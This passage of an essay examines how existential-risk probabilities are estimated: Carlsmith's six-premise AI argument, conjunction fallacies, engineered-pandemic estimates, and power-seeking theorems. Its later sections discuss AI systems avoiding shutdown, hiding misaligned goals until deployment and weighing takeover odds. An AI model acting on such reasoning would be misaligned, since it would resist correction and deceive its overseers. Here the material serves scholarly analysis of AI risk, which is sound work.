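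One person's errors about related premises are unlikely to be independent. Someone who is too gloomy about governments and companies will probably assign too high a probability to premises 3, 4 and 5 together. Carlsmith says that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already worried about it, and he expects this to affect his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Drawing the values at random from ranges narrowed the result a little, but he warned that this misses some of the correlations. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

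The 5 per cent estimate still has some meaning despite these figures, because a range of 1 to 40 per cent excludes one in a million, provided the low value for each premise is as low as someone could reasonably go. A critic who thinks the risk is one in a million has to say which premises Carlsmith rated far too likely. If all six premises had the same probability, it would have to be 10 per cent for the total risk to be one in a million.

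### Detail that persuades too much

People often find a story more believable when it contains more detail, even though every detail it requires is one more thing that could turn out false. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were on average about three times as high. But an invasion and a break together can't be more probable than a break with or without an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of themselves.

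An account of an existential catastrophe can have the same effect. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen builds up one such account through objections and replies. He imagines a doomsday cult that asks an ASI (artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task) to design a virus. A sceptic objects that the system would refuse, and Nielsen replies that people can remove its safeguards cheaply. The sceptic doubts that such a virus is possible, or that anyone really wants to end the world, and Nielsen answers those doubts too. He says the scenario isn't meant to convince anybody, and uses it to show how such arguments usually go.

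His replies affect the probability differently. The reply about safeguards is evidence for a step the story already needed, so it can properly make the story more likely. Naming a cult as the culprit makes the story narrower, because a government or a lone scientist could also be responsible. A reader who becomes more worried about the cult in particular may have been given good evidence about safeguards or may only have found the cult easy to picture.

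Carlsmith's report is less exposed to this problem than most scenarios. He describes many ways an AI system might gain power, including theft, hacking, persuasion and control of automated factories, but premise 5 doesn't depend on any particular one, so adding another example cannot make it less probable. The details his argument requires are in its six premises, and he multiplies by a probability for each. He still has a general doubt, because the whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

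### Steps that lower the answer too much

Multiplying can also make a probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product that seems to follow from simple arithmetic. His best-known example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. That alone doesn't refute the estimate, since things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the method has faults regardless of the outcome.

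One fault is that people don't change their view of the later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. In the six-step argument with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9, suppose an analyst thinks the world is equally likely to be resilient, with every step at 0.5, or fragile, with every step at 0.9. The first step should then get 0.7, the average. But if the first step happens, the world is more likely to be fragile, so the second step should get about 0.76. The credences should keep rising, to about 0.88 for the sixth step, and their product is 27 per cent. An analyst who uses 0.7 for every step gets 12 per cent, less than half as much, even though the multiplication is correct.

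People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 per cent, so each extra step lowers the product, even when that step is almost certain. If someone splits a nearly certain step into three and gives each part 80 per cent, the step's estimated probability falls to about 51 per cent. The product also leaves out any unlisted routes to the same outcome.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems in his report. His comments on the later premises suggest that he revised their probabilities in light of the earlier ones. He writes that premise 4 becomes much more probable once premises 2 and 3 are true, and that by premise 5 "things are looking dire". As a check on the number of steps, he restates the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 per cent), building safe ones is much harder than building attractive unsafe ones (35 per cent), and the unsafe ones disempower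 humanity on a catastrophic scale (20 per cent).

The three figures multiply to 4.6 per cent, slightly less than the longer version's 5.1 per cent. The shorter version should give at least as much, because it covers every scenario in the six-premise version as well as catastrophes that happen without strong incentives to build the systems or without a trillion dollars of damage along the way. Carlsmith says that differences this small are noise, and there is no sign that his extra premises lowered the total. But this is a weak test, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would give the long version to one group and the short version to a second, and ask a third directly about the outcome.

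He accepts that his premises leave out some routes to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on his estimate. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He adds a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count catastrophes in which AI helps people do terrible things, or in which AI systems fail without seeking power.

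The two fallacies bias estimates in opposite directions, so pointing to one doesn't show that an estimate is wrong. A sceptic can say that Carlsmith's scenario is too specific to have a 5 per cent chance, and someone more worried can say that multiplying six probabilities understates the danger, but both then have to argue about the premises. Replacing the chain with a single overall guess wouldn't settle the disagreement either. As Carlsmith notes, an argument with few premises may only obscure how many things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many conditions.

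### Engineered pandemics: three models and a bare number

In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance that biotechnology would cause human extinction. According to the Future of Life Institute, their paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considers biocrime, bioterrorism and biowarfare and uses three models.

The first model uses the 2008 Oxford survey's median of 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic. The second covers accidents in research that makes pathogens more dangerous, with an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that each resulting global pandemic causes an existential catastrophe. On that assumption, even one such pandemic every year for a century would produce a total risk of about 1 per cent, and a single one in the century would produce 0.01 per cent.

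The third model extrapolates from attacks with biological and chemical weapons. It uses a power law, a pattern in which events become rarer at a regular rate as they get larger. The chance that an attack kills more than N people is N to the power of −0.5, so an attack that kills a hundred times as many people is ten times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then about 1 in 71,000. With one attack a year, the risk of one that large is about 0.14 per cent over a century. If one in ten of those caused extinction, the risk of extinction would be 0.014 per cent, about 140 times lower than the survey's answer.

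Each model handles the lack of evidence differently. The survey relies on the opinions of people who had no more cases to observe than anyone else. The accident model can be based partly on laboratory data, but it also requires an estimate of how often a pandemic ends in existential catastrophe, and there are no past examples to count. The power law uses data from real attacks, but it works only if the pattern continues far beyond the largest of them. A small error in the exponent then produces a large error in the estimate. If the exponent were −0.6 instead of −0.5, an attack that kills 5 billion people would be about nine times less likely, and if it were −0.4, about nine times more likely.

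Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is higher than any of these. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examined the relevant pages of *The Precipice* and concluded that they contain very little argument for it. He says that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, but that the pair provide little credible support even for these lower figures.

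Thorstad accepts much of Ord's evidence but disputes what follows from it. Ord lists escapes from high-security laboratories and concludes that the precautions are inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of 1918 or worse. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks another 1918 would have a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects. He adds that a thousand-page report on this kind of research, commissioned by the American government, modelled no outcome with more than 80 million deaths. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and large stockpiles. Thorstad quotes an expert who thinks, from what is known of the programme, that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also objects that Ord ends with a question instead of an argument, asking what will happen when the people able to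 create a pandemic include groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the 1990s.

Thorstad also rejects Ord's claim that the cult sought to destroy humanity. Nielsen says some members were working to bring about an apocalypse that would destroy most of humanity, but expected to be among an elect who would survive. If he is right, the cult is evidence that some groups want mass death, but much weaker evidence that any group wants extinction.

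For a pathogen to cause an existential catastrophe, somebody would have to be able to make a suitable one and be willing to release it, or let it escape. It would then have to spread despite every countermeasure and kill almost everyone, or cause a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Ord's evidence is mostly about the early steps. Thorstad's objection is strongest at the later ones, where the tournament's experts and superforecasters also disagreed most. Ord doesn't give a probability for each step, so a reader can't tell whether he thinks the later steps are fairly likely or thinks there will be so many opportunities that a low chance each time is enough.

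### What the commenters disputed

When Vasco Grilo reposted Thorstad's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended Ord or questioned Thorstad's evidence. Thorstad had written that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes objected that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. He had no figure for how many would kill more than half of those infected, but he thought this was a more useful place to begin.

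Byrnes also thought it was misleading to cite the lack of empirical support for the danger of amateur biology, because Ord's estimate covers a century. Even if amateur biology were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, Byrnes argued, nobody could have observed that yet. He is right that today's data can't settle the question, but they can still provide some evidence. Grilo suggested comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of reading DNA and projecting the trend forward. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so better biotechnology won't necessarily increase the overall risk. He still found it unclear how Ord got from his evidence to an estimate of about 3 per cent.

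Other commenters questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. One, ClimateDoc, looked up the support for it in an earlier post and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. Thorstad had also mentioned that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lowered their median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. Another commenter, JWS, pointed out that he had not mentioned that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 per cent. Ord's figure is about three times the specialists' and more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Grilo noted that the specialists may not have been representative, since about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters.

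These objections seriously weaken Thorstad's appeal to expert opinion, but they weaken his main complaint much less, because none of the commenters supplied the missing argument for 1 in 30. A commenter called calebp wrote that it would be more reasonable for Thorstad to say that Ord's estimate was far above his own prior and that he hadn't seen enough evidence to move so far. Joshua Blake replied that Thorstad had said nearly this when he wrote that experts' doubts called for especially strong arguments. Calebp reread the post and agreed that it was more reasonable than he had thought, but he still wanted to know Thorstad's own estimate and how he had reached it.

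Neither side gives a starting estimate, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about evidence. Thorstad observes that the probabilities of many possible catastrophes are far below one in a million. Someone who starts there will need a very strong argument to reach 1 in 30, while someone who starts at 1 per cent needs only evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The laboratory escapes and the Soviet programme might be enough to bring the second person to 1 in 30 but barely change the first person's estimate.

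### When the missing details are dangerous

Thorstad says he has had trouble getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the biological threat is supposed to be. They may not have a clear answer, or they may have one they think would be irresponsible to publish, and an outside critic can't easily tell which.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) points out that the most direct way to make a strong case for existential risk is to describe a concrete path to extinction. The case improves as the description becomes more specific, but a complete and convincing description would be a recipe for the disaster. His example is an imaginary antimatter bomb that almost anyone could build cheaply. Publishing working instructions would prove the danger beyond dispute, but would also create it. It is safe to publish only the suggestion that a future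 AI system might discover such instructions, but that is easy to dismiss. Nielsen considers it a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument either for or against existential risk from ASI.

Even a vague hint can have consequences. In his later essay, Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to build a bomb was so simple he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out their own plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody built one, perhaps because the material is hard to get. Taylor's silence didn't show that he was right, but readers could consider his record as a designer, and most people who warn about future technologies have no comparable record.

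Secrecy might explain why public evidence is missing, but it doesn't replace that evidence. If people would say the details are too dangerous to share whether their case was strong or weak, hearing them say it should hardly change anyone's mind. The same applies to the Soviet programme. The commenter Larks replied to Thorstad that its most dangerous parts would also have been the most secret, so its apparent failure tells us less than it seems to. This is a good reason to treat the failure as weaker evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the secret parts succeeded, since governments also conceal expensive failures.

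Nielsen's paradox is most serious for risks where a person could carry out the missing step, as with a weapon or a pathogen. Even there, researchers can often publish a good deal, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did. The paradox is less serious for asteroids, because astronomers can publish a dangerous asteroid's orbit without helping anyone cause the impact. Carlsmith's six premises also contain no instructions for causing harm, and anyone can challenge them.

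An independent reviewer could examine the remaining confidential material and report how strong it is without revealing it. This works best when the reviewer began as a sceptic, because outsiders learn little from a favourable report by someone who already agreed with the advocates. Some outsiders will still distrust the report, because they can't check the reviewer's reasoning or the material itself.

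### Looking for weaknesses in place of chains

Some researchers think following single chains of events is the wrong way to study catastrophes. In 2018 the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that the field paid too much attention to hazards and too little to vulnerabilities and exposure. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, a badly built house is vulnerable, and the people living in it are exposed. How they and their government respond also affects how many die. An ordinary hazard may therefore cause a catastrophe if the society it strikes is fragile enough.

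These researchers also study failures that make one another worse. A pandemic might lead governments to close borders, which could cause food shortages in countries that rely on imports, and a bad harvest in the same year could turn the shortages into famine. People will miss this if they ask only whether the virus alone could kill everybody, or if they multiply the probabilities of the separate events as if they were independent. If a global harvest failure and a breakdown in trade each have a 10 per cent chance in some decade, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are independent. But if a harvest failure makes governments ban food exports, raising the chance of a trade breakdown to 50 per cent, the chance of both is 5 per cent.

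Researchers can examine many vulnerabilities now, without knowing which hazard will strike. Lara Mani and colleagues have identified places where volcanoes lie close to major shipping routes, undersea cables and other infrastructure, so that even a moderate eruption could disrupt supplies around the world. A government can measure its grain reserves or test how its power grid performs when a large station fails. Reserves would help after an eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease, so the case for holding them doesn't depend on an accurate probability for any one of the three.

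This approach makes risks harder to compare. Ten hazards can combine in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and researchers have even less evidence about most of these combinations than about the individual hazards. A claim that everything is connected can also become so vague that no observation would count against it. Defenders of single causal chains can fairly ask how a disrupted shipping route leads to extinction or permanent collapse, and a researcher has to name some steps to answer them.

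Resilience also helps more against some dangers than others. Food reserves and spare power stations reduce the harm from a volcanic eruption, but they might help less against the AI systems in Carlsmith's fifth premise, which would make their own plans and might target the reserves.

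## Can general theory make up for missing evidence?

Carlsmith could not observe the AI systems that his six premises are about, so he supported some of the premises with instrumental convergence, a general theory of how agents behave. According to this theory, agents with very different goals will find many of the same things useful, including power. If that is true of capable agents in general, it should also be true of agents nobody has built yet.

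An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants as means to other things. A person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants a bigger yacht can both use money. In 2012 Bostrom claimed that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These goals are usually said to include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many of these count as forms of power, since an agent that is switched off or has no resources can't do much to achieve any goal.

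### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help agents to what they will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the case for existential risk needs. Applied to power, they are:

- Goal Realization: power would raise the chance that an agent achieves its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
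- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Few people would dispute Goal Realization, although *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024) argues that even this kind of claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim, since most people want some money and influence but very few want total and permanent control over everyone else.

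The bank example shows that knowing power is useful isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, because that also depends on what else the agent values. It doesn't show that an AI system would have scruples like Thorstad's.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad focuses on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) because most later theorems build on its result. The result concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

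In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't undo the choice. The room on the right has two places, and the agent can stay in either permanently or move between them. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other immediately. Shutdown is a single state with no exit.

Suppose one of these five places has a reward of 1, the others have none, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. The entrances to the rooms don't matter, because the agent crosses them only once. If the reward is in the shutdown state, the agent should shut down. If it is in either place on the right, the agent should go right. Going right therefore beats shutting down in two cases and loses in one, and the same is true of going left.

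Left and right tie with a single reward, but right has the advantage with two. There are ten ways to put two rewards of 1 in the five places, and going right is better in five of them, worse in three and equally good in two. This is because the agent can spend at most half its time in the left room's second place.

When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they are counting the ways to reshuffle any given set of rewards among the states. They compare two actions, where the states reachable after the first include a copy of the states reachable after the second, with the same layout but different labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many reshufflings favour the first action, which leaves more options, as favour the second. They also prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to settle in any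 one state when others are available. These agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state they can't leave.

The paper defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and leaving out the reward it already has. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent cares about the distant future, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the place on the left where the agent can stay has about 7/12, and either place on the right has 2/3. One random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. This definition doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

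Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, and the paper states that they don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also admit that some reshufflings may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the requirement that agents be optimal and found a similar tendency in many decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can change the choice.

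### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad objects that the theorem supports a premise about agents avoiding shutdown, while the argument needs one about agents trying to disempower humanity. An agent trying to disempower humanity would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but an agent could also avoid shutdown for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to save whales. Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, so this objection applies mainly to people who cite the theorem as if they had.

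He also varies the two-rooms example by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. If so, developers could apparently make their systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

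A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand slightly different ways is hardly better than being shut down. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but thinks it gives up the argument from counting. If a thousand sheep-counting states are worth about as much as one shutdown state, the number of states in a region is weak evidence of whether an agent will go there. The result of the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. The defender can add that real-world states differ in ways that agents might care about, but this assumes something about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

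Thorstad's most serious objection is that reshuffling values is a poor guide to what a particular trained agent will do. He imagines that he can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to reshuffle the four numbers, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best choice. Thorstad's own values are among the other six, and this isn't just luck, because his upbringing and ability to learn made decent values likely. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share of reshufflings that make a crime the best choice, but it wouldn't make him any more dangerous.

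The theorem can't settle this, because it doesn't model how agents acquire their values. But the comparison doesn't show that AI systems will acquire good values. Thorstad offers some evidence that they might. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do when it had something to gain.

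Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a related difficulty the "wise fool problem", in which the models treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some critics argue that a generally intelligent system would examine its goals and might not keep bad ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reply that history seems to offer vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

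### Gallow and "nothing from nothing"

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes almost nothing about an agent's desires and treats them as picked at random. Gallow finds that rational agents would still have some biases, tending to leave less to chance and to preserve their own desires. By Thorstad's account, the third bias is towards keeping options open. None of the three is a bias towards power over other people. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

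Even this short list is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bales and colleagues raise a different problem for both sides. Gallow's negative results assume random desires, but developers don't pick an AI system's desires that way, so a finding about typical goals may not apply to the goals that AI systems actually have.

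Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad draws the general lesson from Gallow's work that someone who assumes very little about how AI systems are built, trained and motivated should not expect strong conclusions about what those systems will do.

Physicists often draw firm conclusions about things nobody has seen, but the discovery of Neptune depended on detailed measurements as well as general theory. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity and decades of measurements of Uranus to work out that another planet must be causing irregularities in its orbit, and he calculated where that planet was. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of searching. From the law alone, Le Verrier could have worked out only how planets move in general.

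Newton's law was also more precise than theories of agency are. It gives the strength of the pull between two masses at any distance, and astronomers had checked it on many planets, moons and comets. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much an AI system wants something, and their definitions of power sometimes conflict. The agents that people have studied most are humans, other animals and human organisations, which all evolved or were created by beings that evolved. A theory tested on these agents may not apply to a trained machine.

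Even Newton's law of gravity failed when Le Verrier extended it to Mercury. In 1859 he explained a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could discover the mistake because Le Verrier's claim was specific enough for them to know where to look. An error would be much harder to catch in a theory that predicted only that agents tend to want more power.

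Less exact theories can also predict unseen things when combined with enough specific facts. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long, and concluded that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Biologists described such a moth in 1903. Natural selection alone doesn't predict how long a moth's tongue will be, but Darwin could infer the length from the orchid. In these cases theory made up for not having seen the planet or the moth, but the predictions still depended on facts about the system in question. With future AI, the missing facts include the AI's goals.

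### How much can anyone predict without knowing the goals?

Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have shown that nobody had a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to prove the part of the claim that is true. He imagines an agent whose preferences are unknown, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also increases its abilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

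Real choices are seldom so clear, because nearly every option closes off some others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will prefer the first position, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict such choices without further information about the agent's goals.

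Nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would be attractive under almost any goal. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts much more about an agent that could gain such power than about AI systems in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest agents can't control everything.

The agent's alternatives matter too. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on peacefully at 0.6. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it values carrying on peacefully at only 0.05, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. The theory doesn't supply either number. Tarsney also notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggested, each of them has complete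 power over the toppings.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the objection that the theorems ignore training. It assumes that training gives an agent some goal, and that everything the agent does in training is optimal for that goal. Several goals often fit the agent's behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

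Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. Training didn't affect the values the agent gives to states it never visited, so any reshuffling of those values fits the training equally well. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the value of shutdown with the value of a state that the agent can keep revisiting, shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can now collect the higher value repeatedly. With n suitable states to swap, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n out of every n + 1 reshuffled goals, or at least 90 per cent of them when n is nine.

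Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions their argument requires. The agent has to care a great deal about the future, no state can have a negative value, and the new situation can't lead back to any state from training. The agent's goal also has to be a random choice among those that fit the training. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, as CoinRun illustrates. The agent there learned a wrong goal that was closely related to the right one. Someone who gave equal weight to every goal that fitted the training would not have expected it to run straight to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent can behave well in training and still have a dangerous goal, but they don't show how likely such goals are.

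Carlsmith relies less on random goals. He argues in his original report that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AI systems with problematic objectives will have incentives to seek it by default. In a 2025 restatement, he again makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, though Thorstad drops these conditions when he sets out the argument. Carlsmith therefore needs to show that agents would seek power once their designers had failed to give them the right objectives, not that most possible agents would.

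Thorstad replies that this still depends on how badly the designers fail. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong objectives but isn't dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Carlsmith's version relies less on instrumental convergence and more on his premise that good objectives are hard to instil, which a theory about the usefulness of power can't establish.

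Tarsney observes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should worry people a great deal. He is right, and a much smaller chance should too. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as attempts to establish plausibility rather than proof. Instrumental convergence can help make power-seeking plausible, but it doesn't yield an estimate of 50 per cent.

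### The dispute over falsifiability

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim much more than plausibility in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers train AI systems to behave in certain ways but don't design their preferences directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect the systems to develop strange preferences that nobody intended. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but left them with a taste for sweet things that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue such preferences even though this would harm humanity.

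Later that year Mechanize, a company that wants to automate most work, published an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which objects that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence and that its theory can't be tested. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and critics of the book want to know which observations its theory rules out before the predicted catastrophe.

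The main claim, that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, is falsifiable in principle. It would be false if someone built such a system and people were still alive long afterwards. But if it is true, nobody will survive to confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as part of the danger, because engineers can test a system while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but must rely on the results once it is strong enough, when they can't correct a mistake.

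They also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. This is a good answer to critics who demand a detailed scenario, but not to those who demand evidence. People are confident about chess programs because they have seen them win many games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligences. The comparison with evolution relies on a single process, and as Carlsmith notes, developers can try to prevent their systems from seeking power, unlike evolution.

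A harder problem is that the theory makes early evidence difficult to interpret. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, predicts that AI systems with misaligned goals would behave well as long as they expected their supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more openly after deployment. If so, both safe and dangerous systems would behave well in tests.

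Someone who believes this can't also treat every case of bad behaviour as strong evidence of danger. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would misbehave in a test 60 per cent of the time and a safe one 30 per cent. By Bayes' rule, misbehaviour should raise the probability of danger to about 67 per cent, and good behaviour should lower it to about 36 per cent. If dangerous systems hide their goals so well that they misbehave only 35 per cent of the time, both kinds of evidence become weaker, because good behaviour lowers the probability only to 48 per cent and misbehaviour raises it only to 54 per cent. Yudkowsky himself argued in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that if an observation would make someone more confident, its absence has to make them less confident.

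More modest versions of the theory make early predictions. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions roughly hold, trained agents should often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have begun to test this kind of claim on real systems. A negative result would be evidence against the theory, though not decisive evidence, because the systems might be too weak or too closely supervised for the effect to appear.

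A claim may be well supported even if it makes no predictions that can be tested soon. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. They can't test this on the Sun before then, but they have observed many other stars at later stages of their lives. A claim that does make a prediction testable soon can still be false. In the 19th century, astronomers explained oddities in Mercury's orbit by predicting a nearby planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. A claim with little support can also turn out to be right, as a lucky guess does.

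Mechanize's charge is therefore strongest as an objection to how well Yudkowsky and Soares support their conclusion. The lack of an early test is no reason to think they are wrong, but it means they have only their theory and analogies to rely on, and these leave too many other outcomes open to justify near certainty. Anyone who is nearly certain of the opposite has the same problem, because a critic who expects today's safety methods to keep working on a superintelligence is also extrapolating to systems that nobody has been able to test.

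## What happens to a probability when the argument behind it may be wrong?

Anyone relying on a theory that can't yet be tested should allow for the chance that it is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include that chance in an estimate. It describes a hypothetical report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's scientists calculated that figure by assuming their argument was sound. Readers can't assume this, because many of a billion arguments that look watertight would have hidden flaws.

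If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

P(X), the total probability of the catastrophe, is a weighted average of P(X | A), its probability if the argument is sound, and P(X | not-A), its probability if the argument is flawed. The weights are P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not-A), the probability that it is flawed. P(X | A) is the only one of these numbers that the report provides.

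Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

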